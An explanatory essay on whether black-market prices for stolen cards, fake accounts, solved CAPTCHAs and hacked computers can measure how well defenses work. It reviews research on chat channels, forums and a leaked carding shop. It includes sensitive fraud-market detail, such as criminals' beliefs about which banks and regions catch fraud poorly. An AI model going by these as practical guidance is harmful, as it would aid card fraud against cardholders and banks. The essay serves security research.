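# Underground Prices of Stolen Cards, Fake Accounts and AI Jailbreaks as Measures of Defense

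## How an attacker's price could measure a defense

Online criminals buy much of what they use. Someone who wants to send spam or buy electronics with another person's money can find stolen card numbers, e-mail accounts and phone verifications at listed prices on forums, in chat channels and in web shops. Researchers have watched these markets since at least the mid-2000s, and some use the prices to measure how well companies defend themselves. If a company makes fake accounts harder to create, their price should rise, and the size of the increase would measure how much harder the company has made it. AI companies now face a similar trade in accounts and in jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should refuse), and in 2026 testers put a dollar figure on a jailbreak without a market price to rely on.

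Here, an attacker input is anything an attacker must obtain before an attack can run, such as a card number, an account or a jailbreak. Its asking price is what a seller advertises, and its sale price is what a buyer pays, which outsiders seldom see.

### Why criminals buy what they need

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) brings together about a decade of research on this trade. Its running example is a spammer who sells knock-off handbags on Twitter and buys the many fake accounts this requires from a specialist. The specialist pays for internet addresses that get around blocklists, workers who solve CAPTCHAs (distorted-text tests meant to block automated programs), and foreign SIM cards that receive the codes some sites text at sign-up. Other suppliers host the shop. An affiliate program takes the victim's payment, arranges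 delivery and gives the spammer a commission, commonly 30–50% of the sale. Early spammers had to run all of this themselves. Buying these services is cheaper because each supplier works at scale and competes with others.

All the money comes from victims. Thomas and colleagues call the activities that bring it in "profit centers" and the suppliers of accounts, CAPTCHA answers and infected computers "support centers", which depend on the profit centers for their income. A defender who raises the price of one input therefore reduces the profit of every scheme that needs it. Margins can be thin enough for this to matter. The survey cites a click rate of 0.13% for spam on social networks, so a thousand messages bring in only one or two visitors, most of whom will presumably buy nothing.

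Here are some of the prices in the survey, most of them from earlier studies.

| Input | Price per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 |
| Twitter accounts | $1–20 |
| Yahoo e-mail accounts | $6–15 |
| Hotmail accounts | $4–30 |
| Phone-verified Facebook accounts | $80–400 |
| Phone-verified Google accounts | $80–500 |
| Malware installations, US or UK computers | $100–180 |
| Malware installations, outside the US, UK and Europe | under $10 |

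A phone-verified account, registered with a code sent to a phone number, costs many times as much as a plain e-mail account. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the phone check. "Technical protections against automated account creation are in truth financial barriers," they write. A CAPTCHA adds about a tenth of a cent to the price of an account, and an e-mail confirmation adds about four cents. Phone verification raised the price of Google accounts from roughly $30 per thousand to $500, although sellers later found easier ways to get foreign SIM cards. By September 2015, when Thomas and Bursztein (2015) summarized the survey in *New research* on Google's security blog, a thousand accounts cost about $170. They also reported that Google had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying how sellers register them in bulk. Both worked on Google's anti-fraud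 team, so Google was using black-market prices to measure its own defenses.

The survey left open whether criminals buy much at these prices. *Plug and Prey?*, a later study of online anonymous markets, examined which parts of the criminal supply chain suppliers have turned into commodities.

### Schechter's cost to break

The proposal to measure security by a price was first made for lawful software. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) thought that customers would pay for security but could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so developers who invested in it gained no advantage over their competitors. Counting security features did not help, since every vendor soon copied every feature. He proposed comparing products by their cost to break, which he defined as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability".

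Schechter took the idea from cryptography, where analysts estimate what an adversary would spend to break a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. If that comes to $1,000, the cipher is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money. He added in a footnote that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the $1,000 over ten or more thefts. Much of the difficulty with underground prices comes from this condition, because criminals specialize in spreading costs.

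Schechter suggested measuring the cost of breaking ordinary software by offering money for flaws. Suppose a firm offers a reward for the first working attack on a competitor's product, and a tester collects it. A criminal could have bought the attack from that tester for the same amount, so the competitor's cost to break is no higher than the reward. For its own product, the firm wants a lower bound. It pays for every distinct flaw reported, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward. To avoid overpaying, the firm can start with a low offer and raise it over time. A tester who could find a flaw cheaply cannot safely wait for the maximum, because somebody else may report it first. Schechter's *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) develops the same idea, using the market price of finding and reporting a defect as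 the measure of quality.

The defender offers this kind of reward and knows what it is for, but the same idea was easily extended to criminal prices. In 2006, Financial Cryptography's blog post *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* discussed a report that Russian hackers had sold an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) for Microsoft Windows at $4,000, and treated that price as a proxy for the strength of the software's security. But the hackers sold to anyone who could pay, so the price of one copy is a poor guide to what the first copy cost to make. Ten buyers would have brought in $40,000. The seller can spread the cost of the exploit over many customers, as the thief in Schechter's footnote spreads a cost over many thefts.

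*Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) sets out a Harvard group's distinction between security strength and security risk; the group included Schechter. Strength depends on the expected cost of finding a flaw, while risk also depends on how many adversaries a system has and what they stand to gain. A price in a criminal market can change with either.

### A model in two parts

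How a price relates to a defense depends on whether the seller has to produce the input or already holds it. Fake accounts are mostly of the first kind. For each attempt to register one, the seller pays for an internet address, a CAPTCHA answer and perhaps a phone number, and the site blocks some of the attempts. If an attempt costs *c* and a share *s* of attempts succeeds, the seller needs 1/*s* attempts on average to get one account, so:

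cost of one working unit = *c* / *s*

If an attempt to create an account costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, each account costs an average of *c*/*s* to produce. Competitors can undercut sellers who charge much more than this, and sellers who charge less lose money, so competition pushes the price toward *c*/*s* plus some margin. As an invented example, if an attempt costs 1 cent and half of attempts succeed, an account costs 2 cents to produce. If only a tenth succeed, it costs 10 cents. An observer who knew the cost per attempt and saw accounts selling at 10 cents could conclude that the site was stopping about nine attempts in ten.

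Compared with a site that blocks nothing, a site that blocks half of all attempts doubles the cost of an account. Blocking 90% multiplies it by ten, and blocking 99% by a hundred. A mediocre defense therefore raises the price only a little, but a small improvement to a very good defense raises it sharply.

Some methods also have an upfront cost. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues calculated when writing software to solve a new type of CAPTCHA would be cheaper than hiring people. Human solvers were available at 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs. If the program cost $10,000 to write and got 30% of its answers right, it would need 20 million correct answers, from more than 65 million attempts, to break even. Websites usually changed the test long before that, and the operator of one solving service told the researchers that writing solvers was "a big waste of time". The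 market price of a solved CAPTCHA therefore came from human wages and measured how hard the tests were for people, whom they were never supposed to stop. This is consistent with Schechter's definition, which uses the lowest cost by any route, but it means that a price may carry no information about the particular obstacle the defender cares about.

Stolen card numbers belong to the other kind. The theft has already happened, and the seller's past costs do not bind anyone. What limits the price is the buyer's side:

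highest price a buyer will pay = share that works × expected proceeds from one that works

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a working card brings the buyer $50 after expenses. If half the cards in a batch still work, a buyer who cannot test them first will pay at most $25 each. If banks get faster at cancelling cards and only a tenth still work, that maximum falls to $5. When cards are scarce, buyers bid the price up toward the maximum, and when there is a glut, sellers may accept almost any price. Ellis (2026) similarly writes in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a software flaw has no intrinsic price, only the payoff a specific buyer expects from it, less the costs of finding it, keeping it working and losing it over time.

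### Which way the price moves

In both examples, a better defense cuts the share that works from half to a tenth, but the price rises fivefold for accounts and falls to a fifth for cards. A defense that makes the input harder to obtain raises its price by increasing the cost of an attempt, lowering the success rate or, for goods already in stock, slowing the arrival of new ones. The price falls when a defense makes the input less useful after purchase, because buyers will not pay as much. A falling price can therefore mean that a defense is working, depending on which kind it is.

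When sellers must produce an input, its price may hardly move as defenses improve, because nobody will keep selling it below cost. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that an account costs 10 cents to produce and can send 100 messages before the site shuts it off, and that each message is worth 0.2 cents to the spammer. The account is worth 20 cents, but competition among sellers has brought its price down to about 10. If the site learns to shut accounts off after 60 messages, each account is worth 12 cents and still sells for about 10. If the site shuts them off after 40, each is worth 8 cents and sales stop, so there are none left to observe. Before that point, demand may even grow, because a spammer who still makes a profit needs more accounts to send the same number of messages.

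For this reason, an attacker's cost per unit of abuse is a better basis for comparison than the price per account alone. This cost is what the attacker pays for each message, purchase or query that gets through, after failures and shut-offs. A 5-cent account good for 10 messages costs half a cent per message, while a 10-cent account good for 100 messages costs a tenth of a cent. The 5-cent account costs five times as much per message, so the site it belongs to has the stronger defense. At the click rate of 0.13% mentioned above, a spammer would pay about $3.85 per visitor with the 5-cent account and about 77 cents with the 10-cent account.

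The same calculation applies to CAPTCHA answers. Motoyama and colleagues describe a customer who needs 1,000 correct answers, each within 30 seconds, from a service that charges $2 per thousand and delivers 70% correctly and in time. The effective price of those 1,000 correct answers is $2 × (1/0.70), or $2.86. When they tested real services, ImageToText, the most expensive at $20 per thousand, was better value than a $2 competitor for anyone who needed answers within eight seconds.

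Calculating the cost per unit requires the survival time, which is how long a bought card or account keeps working before the defender shuts it off. Survival time varies widely between inputs. A CAPTCHA answer works once, a hijacked account works until its owner takes it back, and a kit of browser exploits works until the victims have updated their software. Thomas and colleagues list durability among the things researchers should track, along with prices, criminal revenue and how quickly a supply recovers after a takedown. They also describe websites as both raising the cost of accounts and shortening the time in which a fake one can do anything. These two measures push the price in opposite directions, so a site that uses both may see no change in the price.

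### Other reasons a price changes

Demand is the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference in price. The malware installations in the table cost $100–180 per thousand in the United States and Britain and less than $10 in much of the world. Thomas and colleagues attribute this gap to demand, since banking trojans earn more where card data is worth more, so it doesn't show that American computers are ten times better protected. Demand can also change within a day. Motoyama and colleagues found that CAPTCHA services turned away low bidders at busy hours. For the same CAPTCHAs, one service, DeCaptcher, solved 8 a second at the base price of $2 per thousand and 18 a second a few minutes later, when they offered $5.

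Vlcek's recent *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that finding software flaws has not become a commodity, because brokers pay more than ever for working exploits even though a query to an AI model costs pennies. Vlcek was writing for a company that sells automated flaw-finding. High prices are consistent with his argument, but they could also result from buyers having more money or wanting exploits more.

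Supply shocks are harder to interpret, since they may come from the defender or from elsewhere. A large breach can put millions of card numbers on sale at once and lower the price, however well banks protect cards. A takedown reduces supply and raises the price, usually only briefly. After the network operator McColo lost its connections in 2008, spam fell by more than 35%, but within five months the spammers had moved to other providers. A price measured soon after a takedown reflects the shortage, and one measured half a year later may show no effect.

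Cheaper attack tools and cheaper labor lower prices even where the defense has not weakened. For example, advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved in 2007, $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and commonly 75 cents by 2010. Meanwhile, websites were revising their tests to defeat software, so the tests were if anything getting harder. Motoyama and colleagues attribute the fall to competition between services and to recruiters moving from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Someone who saw only these prices would have concluded that CAPTCHAs had lost more than nine-tenths of their strength.

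Sellers also charge for legal risk. When the United States government seized the assets of Liberty Reserve, a digital currency popular with criminals, people who traded through it stood to lose their balances. A prudent seller raises prices to cover the risk of another seizure. Banks openly charge for risk too. Those that process payments for high-risk merchants, including spam shops, charge fees of 10–20% and hold back a fifth of the money for one to three months. Police pressure can therefore raise the price of an account even if the site that issued it does nothing.

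Finally, criminals cheat each other, and underground forums are full of offers that are scams or wildly overpriced. Where buyers cannot judge quality beforehand, bad goods may drive out good ones, which economists call a lemon market. Thomas and colleagues name telling valid prices from inflated ones as a major unsolved problem. For example, the main sellers of CAPTCHA answers charged $1–2 per thousand, while others charged over $20. Some of that gap reflected quality, as the ImageToText result shows, and some came from captive customers. One program for registering e-mail accounts in bulk sent its users to a solving service that charged more than $20, until an outside programmer wrote a plug-in for DeCaptcher that cut the cost by more than a factor of ten.

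Comparing two prices from the same seller at the same time can sometimes hold most of these causes constant. In December 2009 Microsoft put a new test on one of its websites that asked visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. About six weeks later DeCaptcher began to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual rate. The seller's legal exposure and reputation were the same for both products, and presumably so were the workers, so the remaining explanations are the test itself and the demand for answers to it. If the test explains the whole difference, getting past the photographs cost four-tenths of a cent per answer, about twice as much as getting past distorted text.

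## Card data sold in chat channels, and the doubt about advertised prices

In the mid-2000s thieves advertised stolen card numbers on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), public chat rooms that anyone could join under a nickname. Thomas and Martin (2006), in *The Underground Economy*, counted 35 to 40 particularly active servers. (Rob Thomas, of the security group Team Cymru, is not the Thomas of the 2015 survey.) Scripts repeated the sellers' advertisements around the clock, and one seller added a note that he was asleep and would answer when he could. He asked $1 for an American card number, $2 for a British one and $10 for a card with the owner's Social Security and driver's license numbers. Another seller asked $3 a card, or $2 each for a hundred.

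### What the 2007 study counted

Franklin, Paxson and colleagues (2007) analyzed seven months of chat logs, from January to August 2006, in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants*. The logs held every public message from one kind of channel on several IRC networks, more than 13 million messages from over 100,000 nicknames. Most were repeats posted by advertising scripts. The logs did not include private messages, where buyers and sellers settled most of their deals.

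The researchers labeled 3,789 randomly chosen lines by hand and trained software on most of them to recognize particular kinds of ads. When the software flagged a message as an offer of hacked computers, it was right 68% of the time, but it found only 43% of such offers. In the hand-labeled lines, offers to sell outnumbered requests to buy by more than two to one. Bank logins were the most common goods for sale, and the most common service was that of cashiers, who turn stolen accounts into cash.

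Although card data dominated the channels, the study's only price series is for hacked computers. Franklin and colleagues picked out the advertisements that contained a dollar figure, removed repeats, and read the asking prices from a random sample. They called this price the "cost to buy" and compared it with Schechter's cost to break. If a website can withstand an attack from 1,000 hacked computers, the price of 1,000 computers measures the strength of its defense. The study gives two prices for 1,000 computers in January, $100,000 in one passage and $10,000 in another. The lower figure is probably right, because the price chart stops at $35 a machine. Franklin and colleagues also proposed using prices to track supply. If demand holds steady for a short period, a falling price means that supply has grown, even when nobody can count the hacked computers directly. They cautioned that the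 metric still needed validation.

The study's best-known number, its estimate of the criminals' wealth, is based on card numbers that people posted in the open channel, not on asking prices. People posted them either as free samples or in requests to an automated program that offered to check them. Franklin and colleagues found 100,490 different numbers, of which 87,143 passed the checksum that card numbers carry to catch typing errors. They multiplied the 87,143 by $427.50, the median loss per victim of card fraud in a 2006 report by the Internet Crime Complaint Center, and got over $37 million. Adding the bank account balances that sellers had claimed brought the total to over $93 million.

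The total assumes that every card was live and that thieves emptied every account. It also includes $15.9 million listed as mortgage balances, which are normally debts. Franklin and colleagues thought the figure was probably too high for the data they saw, but possibly only a fraction of the true wealth, because sellers presumably held back far more than they gave away.

Bloggers liked the study but had doubts about the data. Schneier on Security's *Understanding the Black Market in Internet Crime* called the data "extremely noisy". Shostack + Friends' *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (2007) pointed out that nobody had explained how the networks and channels were chosen. Savage, a coauthor of the study, later told Farrow in *Interview with Stefan Savage* that the team had got hold of a big trace of IRC data, so someone else may have chosen them.

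### Lemons and rippers

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009), two researchers at Microsoft, argued that accounts of a thriving market made very little sense. The security company Symantec had found card numbers on offer for $0.50 to $12, some with thousands of dollars available on them. A thief who could not get the money out himself should be able to find a cashier to do it. Thomas and Martin reported that cashiers took half, which would leave the thief $1,000 from a $2,000 card, far more than the 50 cents he might get by selling the number.

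One of their examples is doubtful. They cite a chat in which 40,000 accounts, worth $10 million in all, were valued at less than $500. In the exchange that Thomas and Martin printed, the man asking is told $250 to $500 and replies that he will retire in a month. He seems to have taken this as the price per account, which would make his collection worth at least $10 million. The advertised card prices raise the same puzzle without this exchange.

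Herley and Florêncio's explanation comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about used cars. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. Every car should be sold, but only the owner knows how good his car is. At a price of $1,000, owners keep any car worth more than that to them, so the cars on offer are worth $500 to their owners on average and $750 to buyers, who won't pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $300 to its owner and $450 to a buyer, so nobody buys at that price either. The same happens at every price, so no car is sold.

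Stolen data fits this argument better than cars do. A buyer of a used car can at least look under the hood. A buyer of a bank login has to take the seller's word for the balance, because a screenshot is easy to alter and anyone who receives the password already has the goods. The seller can also sell the same login to ten people, who then race each other to empty the account. A buyer who changes the password to keep the others out usually triggers an e-mail to the real owner. (Buyers of cut-price access to AI models have a similar problem when a reseller supplies a cheaper model under an expensive one's name.)

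Many sellers, known to other criminals as "rippers", never meant to deliver anything. To keep them out, channel administrators gave a mark of approval to sellers who had posted enough working card numbers, which others could test with, for example, a $1 donation to charity. A ripper with a ruined reputation could return under another nickname. The administrators weren't reliable either. Their automated program had a command that was supposed to look up a card's credit limit, and The Register reported that earlier observers believed some of these programs were connected to card companies' databases. Franklin and colleagues read the source code of one and found that it calculated an answer from the card number without looking anything up. Users gave the command 25,696 different card numbers, about a quarter of those in the logs, and the administrators may well have kept them.

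### A tax on every trade

Rippers act like a tax on criminals who deal honestly. If one purchase in five is from a ripper, buyers get nothing for a fifth of their money, so they offer less to every seller, including those who deliver. Governments try not to tax a trade out of existence, but rippers act separately, and each has an interest in cheating as many people as he can before the others do. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the tax to be close to the highest the market could bear.

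They illustrated its size with round numbers. A stolen card leads to about $350 of fraud, according to a survey of victims. If banks stop 90% of it, a genuine card is worth $35 to a buyer. If cards sell for $3.50, a buyer who wants to double his money needs an average of $7 back per card. He gets that when one card in five is genuine, which means 80% of the cards come from rippers. Out of 1,000 sales, honest sellers earn $700, rippers earn $2,800 and buyers make a profit of $3,500.

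The 80% follows from the assumption about banks. No one has observed it, and other assumptions fit the same price equally well. Below is the same calculation with different values for the banks, with the price still at $3.50 and the buyer still wanting to double his money.

| Fraud the banks stop | Worth of a genuine card | Share of cards from rippers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $70 | 90% |
| 90% | $35 | 80% |
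| 95% | $17.50 | 60% |
| 98% | $7 | none |

I would not trust any single row, and the price alone can't show which one is right. A price of $3.50 per card is consistent with banks that are mediocre at stopping fraud and many sellers who cheat their buyers, or with banks that are excellent at stopping fraud and sellers who are honest.

If the ripper share fell from 80% to 40% while banks still stopped 90% of fraud, the same buyer would pay $10.50 instead of $3.50 for cards that are no harder to steal or use. Franklin and colleagues proposed inferring changes in the supply of hacked computers from their price, but doing the same here would give the wrong answer.

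Defenders can also create distrust. Franklin and colleagues suggested that defenders could register many false sellers, win approval for them by copying card numbers from one channel to another, and then take buyers' money and deliver nothing. They could also slander honest sellers. Herley and Florêncio calculated the effect on a market in which a card costs the seller $1 to obtain, sells for $1.25 and brings the buyer $1.50. If 1,000 cards a day are on offer and defenders add 1,000 worthless ones, the average card brings the buyer 75 cents. That is less than an honest seller's cost, so trade stops. They added that criminals were already doing all this to each other.

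### Who still trades in the open

Herley and Florêncio argue that capable criminals mostly avoid open channels. After one good deal, it makes sense to go back to the same partner, and groups of people who trust each other avoid the ripper tax altogether. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 why companies exist in much the same way, arguing that people form lasting arrangements when buying in the market is costly or uncertain. As evidence, Herley and Florêncio pointed to one gang, Rockphish, to which other researchers attributed about half of all phishing attacks.

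The open channels are left to newcomers, people looking for partners, rippers who cheat other criminals, and thieves with goods they cannot turn into cash. A thief who could drain a $2,000 account, or who had a trusted cashier, would have no reason to advertise it for pennies. The cheap accounts in the channels are therefore probably the ones that are easy to steal and hard to use. This is a serious problem for a price metric, because the closed groups probably cause most of the losses and their costs never appear in an advertisement.

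Herley and Florêncio's argument is partly deduction, because they could not observe the closed groups either. A simpler possible explanation for the low prices, which they partly accept, is that banks catch most of the fraud, so a card number is worth a few dollars. They showed that it is impossible to tell from the advertisements how much of the discount is due to the banks.

### Advertisements are not sales

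None of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed documented a completed sale of stolen goods. Symantec nevertheless added up the asking prices of all the card data it saw and got $163 million. It then estimated the "potential" value at $5.3 billion by assuming $350 of fraud on each card. Herley and Florêncio's own estimate was $82 million, assuming that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money. They considered even this high.

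Averages of asking prices are biased upward, because a seller who asks too much and sells nothing can leave his advertisement up for months, raising the average more than a seller with a realistic price and many customers. An asking price can also be far more than a buyer could afford. Sellers reportedly charged $80 per million spam messages, but researchers who infiltrated one spamming network watched a campaign of 350 million messages bring in 28 sales and $2,731.88. Sending it would have cost $28,000 at the advertised rate.

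Researchers can estimate sale prices more accurately by buying the goods themselves, as a team later did with Twitter accounts, or by studying a shop's leaked sales records.

### Escrow, reputation and fixed prices

The best reply to Herley and Florêncio is that criminals had the same problem as honest traders and solved it in the same ways. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that counter uncertainty about quality. Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, in *Then and Now*, compared a failed forum for stolen cards with a very active one for exploits and other attack tools, and concluded that criminal markets had matured into something like eBay. The Innovation Group's *On the maturity of the Cyber crime markets* attributes the difference to the move from chat channels to forums, where administrators can control who joins and enforce rules. The comparison is less conclusive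 for cards, because a buyer can try an exploit on his own computer but has to charge a card to test it, which may alert the bank.

Evidence from card forums is mixed. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (Haslebacher, Onaolapo and Stringhini, 2016) followed five forums from April to June 2015 and collected 987 offers. Average prices were $10.08 for card numbers, $34.52 for magnetic-stripe data for cloning cards, and $31.82 for cards with further personal details such as a date of birth. Four of the forums offered escrow, in which the forum holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Only one, Altenen, had a reputation system comparable to eBay's, and another had its feedback system switched off.

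Escrow protects buyers from sellers who deliver nothing, but it is expensive for small purchases. Altenen charged $5 to $30 per transaction, which would add at least 50% to the asking price of a single $10 card. Escrow also ends at delivery, and the card may stop working later that day or have been sold to several other buyers.

Reputation does help, mainly for the few sellers who have one. About 70% of the sellers in the five forums showed no sign of having sold anything, while a single seller received 44% of the public endorsements that buyers leave after a deal. That seller's prices are probably informative. But most of the advertisements in an overall average come from people with no visible customers, some of them presumably rippers. Haslebacher and colleagues cite one expert's guess that 30% of sellers are rippers, well below the 80% in Herley and Florêncio's example. They also warn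 that buyers may have paid less than the advertised price.

The doubt about advertised prices is weaker for shops with fixed prices. Buyers can't haggle, so a card that sells does so at the asking price, and a shop that wants customers to return has a reason not to cheat them. Haslebacher and colleagues found more than two dozen such shops but left them out because they were studying forums. A list price still doesn't show how many cards sold or how many of them worked, and it doesn't cover criminals who never use a shop. A shop with a good reputation can also charge more for the same cards, so its prices may rise even if banks cancel stolen cards no faster than before.

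## Stolen cards in online shops

By the mid-2010s much of the trade in stolen cards had moved from chat channels and forums to carding shops, websites that sell stolen payment card data at listed prices. A customer opens an account, deposits Bitcoin and searches the stock by bank, card type, postal code or price. Thieves supply the cards and get a share of each sale. Researchers have both the listings and the sales records of one large shop.

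### Two products and two defenses

The shops sell data for two kinds of fraud. Criminals copy magnetic-stripe data, which a terminal reads when someone swipes a card, onto blank cards to use in physical stores. They use card details, meaning the number, expiry date, printed security code and often the billing postal code, to buy things online. The stripe carries a different security code from the printed one, so each type of data is mostly useless for the other kind of fraud. Thieves get stripe data from malware on stores' payment terminals and from skimmers, which are reading devices hidden in ATMs and gas pumps. They get card details from hacked online merchants and infected home computers.

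Stolen cards cost more when merchants protect card data better, because the supply shrinks, and less when banks block the cards faster. If merchants got worse at protecting data while banks got better at stopping fraud, both changes would lower the price.

### Prices collected from outside

Bulakh and Gupta, in *Characterizing Credit Card Black Markets on the Web*, copied listings from three carding shops between July 2014 and February 2015. When two of the shops began using Cloudflare, a service that blocks automated visitors, the researchers had to rewrite their program to work through an ordinary browser. One of the two, 2pac.cc, then went offline after its owner was arrested. Its replacement, dumps.pw, required someone to solve a new CAPTCHA about every 100 minutes. The researchers found 133,592 different cards listed, at an average price of $10.92. They bought none, for legal reasons,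 so they could not check how many worked.

The price depended on where a buyer could use the card, which bank issued it and in which country. At rescator.cm, stripe data averaged $16.25 and card details $8.47. Across the three shops, American Express cards averaged $8.75 and FIA Card Services cards $13.37. American cards averaged $10.25, Australian ones $23.76 and Nepalese ones $80. Business cards averaged $18.14, more than twice as much as prepaid cards, and Bulakh and Gupta attribute the difference to higher credit limits.

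Bulakh and Gupta suggested that American cards might be cheap because American banks were better at detecting fraud. But 82% of the cards on sale were American, so the large supply would explain the low price equally well. The National Institute of Justice's *International Market for Stolen Credit Card Data* (2014) summarizes a study of 13 forums in which prices were lower for countries with more data for sale.

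Between the summer of 2014 and the following winter, the average price of stripe data at rescator.cm rose by $3.84, even though thieves had broken into several more companies in the meantime. Bulakh and Gupta attribute the rise to better cards from the new breaches. A large theft adds to the supply, but the cards are also fresh, so more of them still work.

Almost 70% of the cards cost $10 or less, which is roughly what a bank pays to reissue one. Bulakh and Gupta therefore remarked that a bank might save money by buying back its own cards.

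Forum prices from about the same time differed by country in a similar way. Haslebacher and colleagues found sellers asking an average of $5.46 for the details of a standard American card and $11.94 for a British one. Stripe data averaged $19.17 for a standard American card and $41.75 for a European one. Gold cards cost more, up to $58.50 for European stripe data.

### Four years of sales

Someone hacked a large carding shop, and a copy of its database reached a group at New York University. In *Swiped*, Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues used it to study what customers bought and how much they paid. They did not name the shop, which was still open. To check that the records were genuine, they compared them with data security companies had copied from the shop's website, and confirmed that the database included test purchases made on behalf of banks. Of 260,000 Bitcoin addresses in the records,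 96.2% also appeared on the public blockchain.

From January 2015 to January 2019, the shop listed over 19 million cards, about 97% of them as magnetic stripe data, and took in $103.9 million. It refunded $34.1 million of this and paid $46 million to the thieves who supplied the cards. That left up to $23.8 million for the two administrators, before wages, advertising and hosting.

Customers bought 84% of the card details but only 40% of the stripe data, although prices for stripe data started at 21 cents. These figures cast doubt on Bulakh and Gupta's estimate, made from outside the shop, that rescator.cm sold 56,976 of the 58,684 cards it listed over about three months, or 97%. They presumably counted a card as sold when it disappeared from the site, but a shop can also withdraw a card.

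The prices themselves agree better.

| Prices | Stripe data | Card details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rescator.cm, average list price, October 2014 to February 2015 | $16.25 | $8.47 |
| Forums, average asking price for a standard American card, April to June 2015 | $19.17 | $5.46 |
| Leaked shop, median sale price, 2015 | $15.66 | $5.46 |
| Leaked shop, median sale price, 2018 | $12.75 | $14.55 |

Two of the prices match to the cent only by luck, since the forum figure is an average for one type of American card and the shop figure is a median over everything the shop sold. Still, someone who followed only the listings in 2015 would have got roughly the right prices. The main error would have come from discounts. The shop cut prices for old stock, bulk packages and loyal customers, and the cuts averaged $4.49 on stripe data, a quarter of the list price, and $1.33 on card details. An outsider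 who regularly copied the whole site could have seen the advertised discounts, but probably not the loyalty discounts or the refunds.

### Why some cards cost more

Before putting a new batch on sale, the shop tested 20 random cards from it and advertised the share that worked. Aliapoulios and colleagues trained a model to predict the list price of stripe data, and this share mattered more than everything else in the model combined. Batches in which more than 95% of cards worked started at an average of $56.75, 2.3 times the $24.23 average for batches in which less than 40% worked. If buyers paid strictly in proportion to the share that worked, the ratio would be at least 2.4. The small shortfall may come from refunds, which reduce the buyer's loss on a dead card.

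For 50 cents, the shop would check a card the customer had just bought, presumably by attempting a small purchase, and refund the customer if the bank declined it. The shop also sold each card only once. Both policies reduce the lemon problem that made the chat channels so hard to interpret. The shop refunded 1.9 million purchases of stripe data, a quarter of the total, worth $33.5 million. After refunds, customers paid $65.6 million for about 5.6 million cards, or $11.71 each. Working cards must have cost more on average, because 46% of the stripe data was nonrefundable and some of those cards surely didn't work.

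The price of stripe data also fell the longer it was on sale. Customers paid a median of $18.48 for newly listed cards and $2.91 for those on sale for 20 weeks or more. The operators told customers that banks were finding the breached merchants. A bank looks for a store that cards with reported fraud have in common and flags every other card used there, so fewer cards from a stolen batch still work each week. Card details often have no single store in common, according to the operators, and their price stayed about the same as they aged.

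This decline comes closest of all the prices in the records to measuring how long stolen cards stayed usable, but it probably makes that time look shorter than it was. Customers picked the best cards first, so the cards left after 20 weeks would have been less attractive even if banks had cancelled none. Aliapoulios and colleagues also could not check the operators' explanation.

The differences between banks were large. These figures are for stripe data from American cards.

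| Issuer or type | Median sale price | Share sold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USAA Savings Bank | $22.17 | 83.2% |
| Capital One | $21.42 | 42.1% |
| Wells Fargo | $4.12 | 27.3% |
| Chase | $3.00 | 27.4% |
| American Express | $2.91 | 27.0% |
| Medium-sized issuers | $14.28 | 53.4% |
| Small issuers | $14.45 | 55.2% |
| All credit cards | $15.28 | 38.7% |
| Debit cards, except prepaid | $10.20 | 39.6% |
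| Prepaid debit cards | $14.45 | 67.6% |

Buyers evidently expected to get more out of some banks' cards than others, since no one would have paid $22 for a USAA card if a cheaper Chase card had been as useful. A glut of Chase cards therefore cannot be the whole reason they were cheap. Aliapoulios and colleagues concluded that buyers saw differences in how well banks stopped fraud. Part of the price gap may come from the cards' age, since the shop probably sold more of its surplus Chase cards late and at a discount.

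Prices also reflect what criminals believed about a bank's defenses, and those beliefs may have been wrong. Buyers spent nearly a dollar per inhabitant on stripe data from South Carolina, 60% more than for any other state. The shop's support staff had been telling customers to use stripe data in the southeastern United States, where the staff believed defenses were weaker. Aliapoulios and colleagues acknowledged that this belief might be a myth among criminals. Stripe data from Chinese cards sold for a median of $52.21, and the shopkeeper told customers that Chinese banks were bad at spotting fraud committed in America.

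### Chip cards

A chip encodes each transaction differently, so copying it does not give a thief a working card. American banks added chips to cards that still had stripes, and thieves could copy the stripe whenever a store swiped the card. From October 1, 2015, the card networks made stores liable for counterfeit fraud if they swiped a card that had a chip. This gave stores a reason to stop swiping, but in 2018 they still read the stripe for 43.3% of in-person payments in the United States.

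Suppliers added an average of 38,800 stolen cards a week to the shop in 2015 and 93,600 in 2018. In the last two years of the records, 85% of the stolen magnetic stripe data came from cards that had a chip.

Around the time of the new rule, customers paid a median of $20.37 for stripe data from a card with a chip and $14.45 for data from one without. By early 2016 the median for chip cards had fallen to $9.76, and it stayed below the price for chipless cards from then on. Customers bought 84% of the chipless American cards that suppliers added after the rule took effect, but only 35% of those with chips.

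The comparison of chip and chipless cards holds the shop and the time constant, as Motoyama and colleagues' comparison of two CAPTCHAs did, so it gives better evidence about a defense than most prices do. More than half of the chip cards added after the rule were credit cards, compared with 23% of the chipless ones. Credit cards normally sell for more than debit cards, so the chip cards should have cost more if chips had made no difference. They cost less, so the chip's effect on price was probably larger than the gap.

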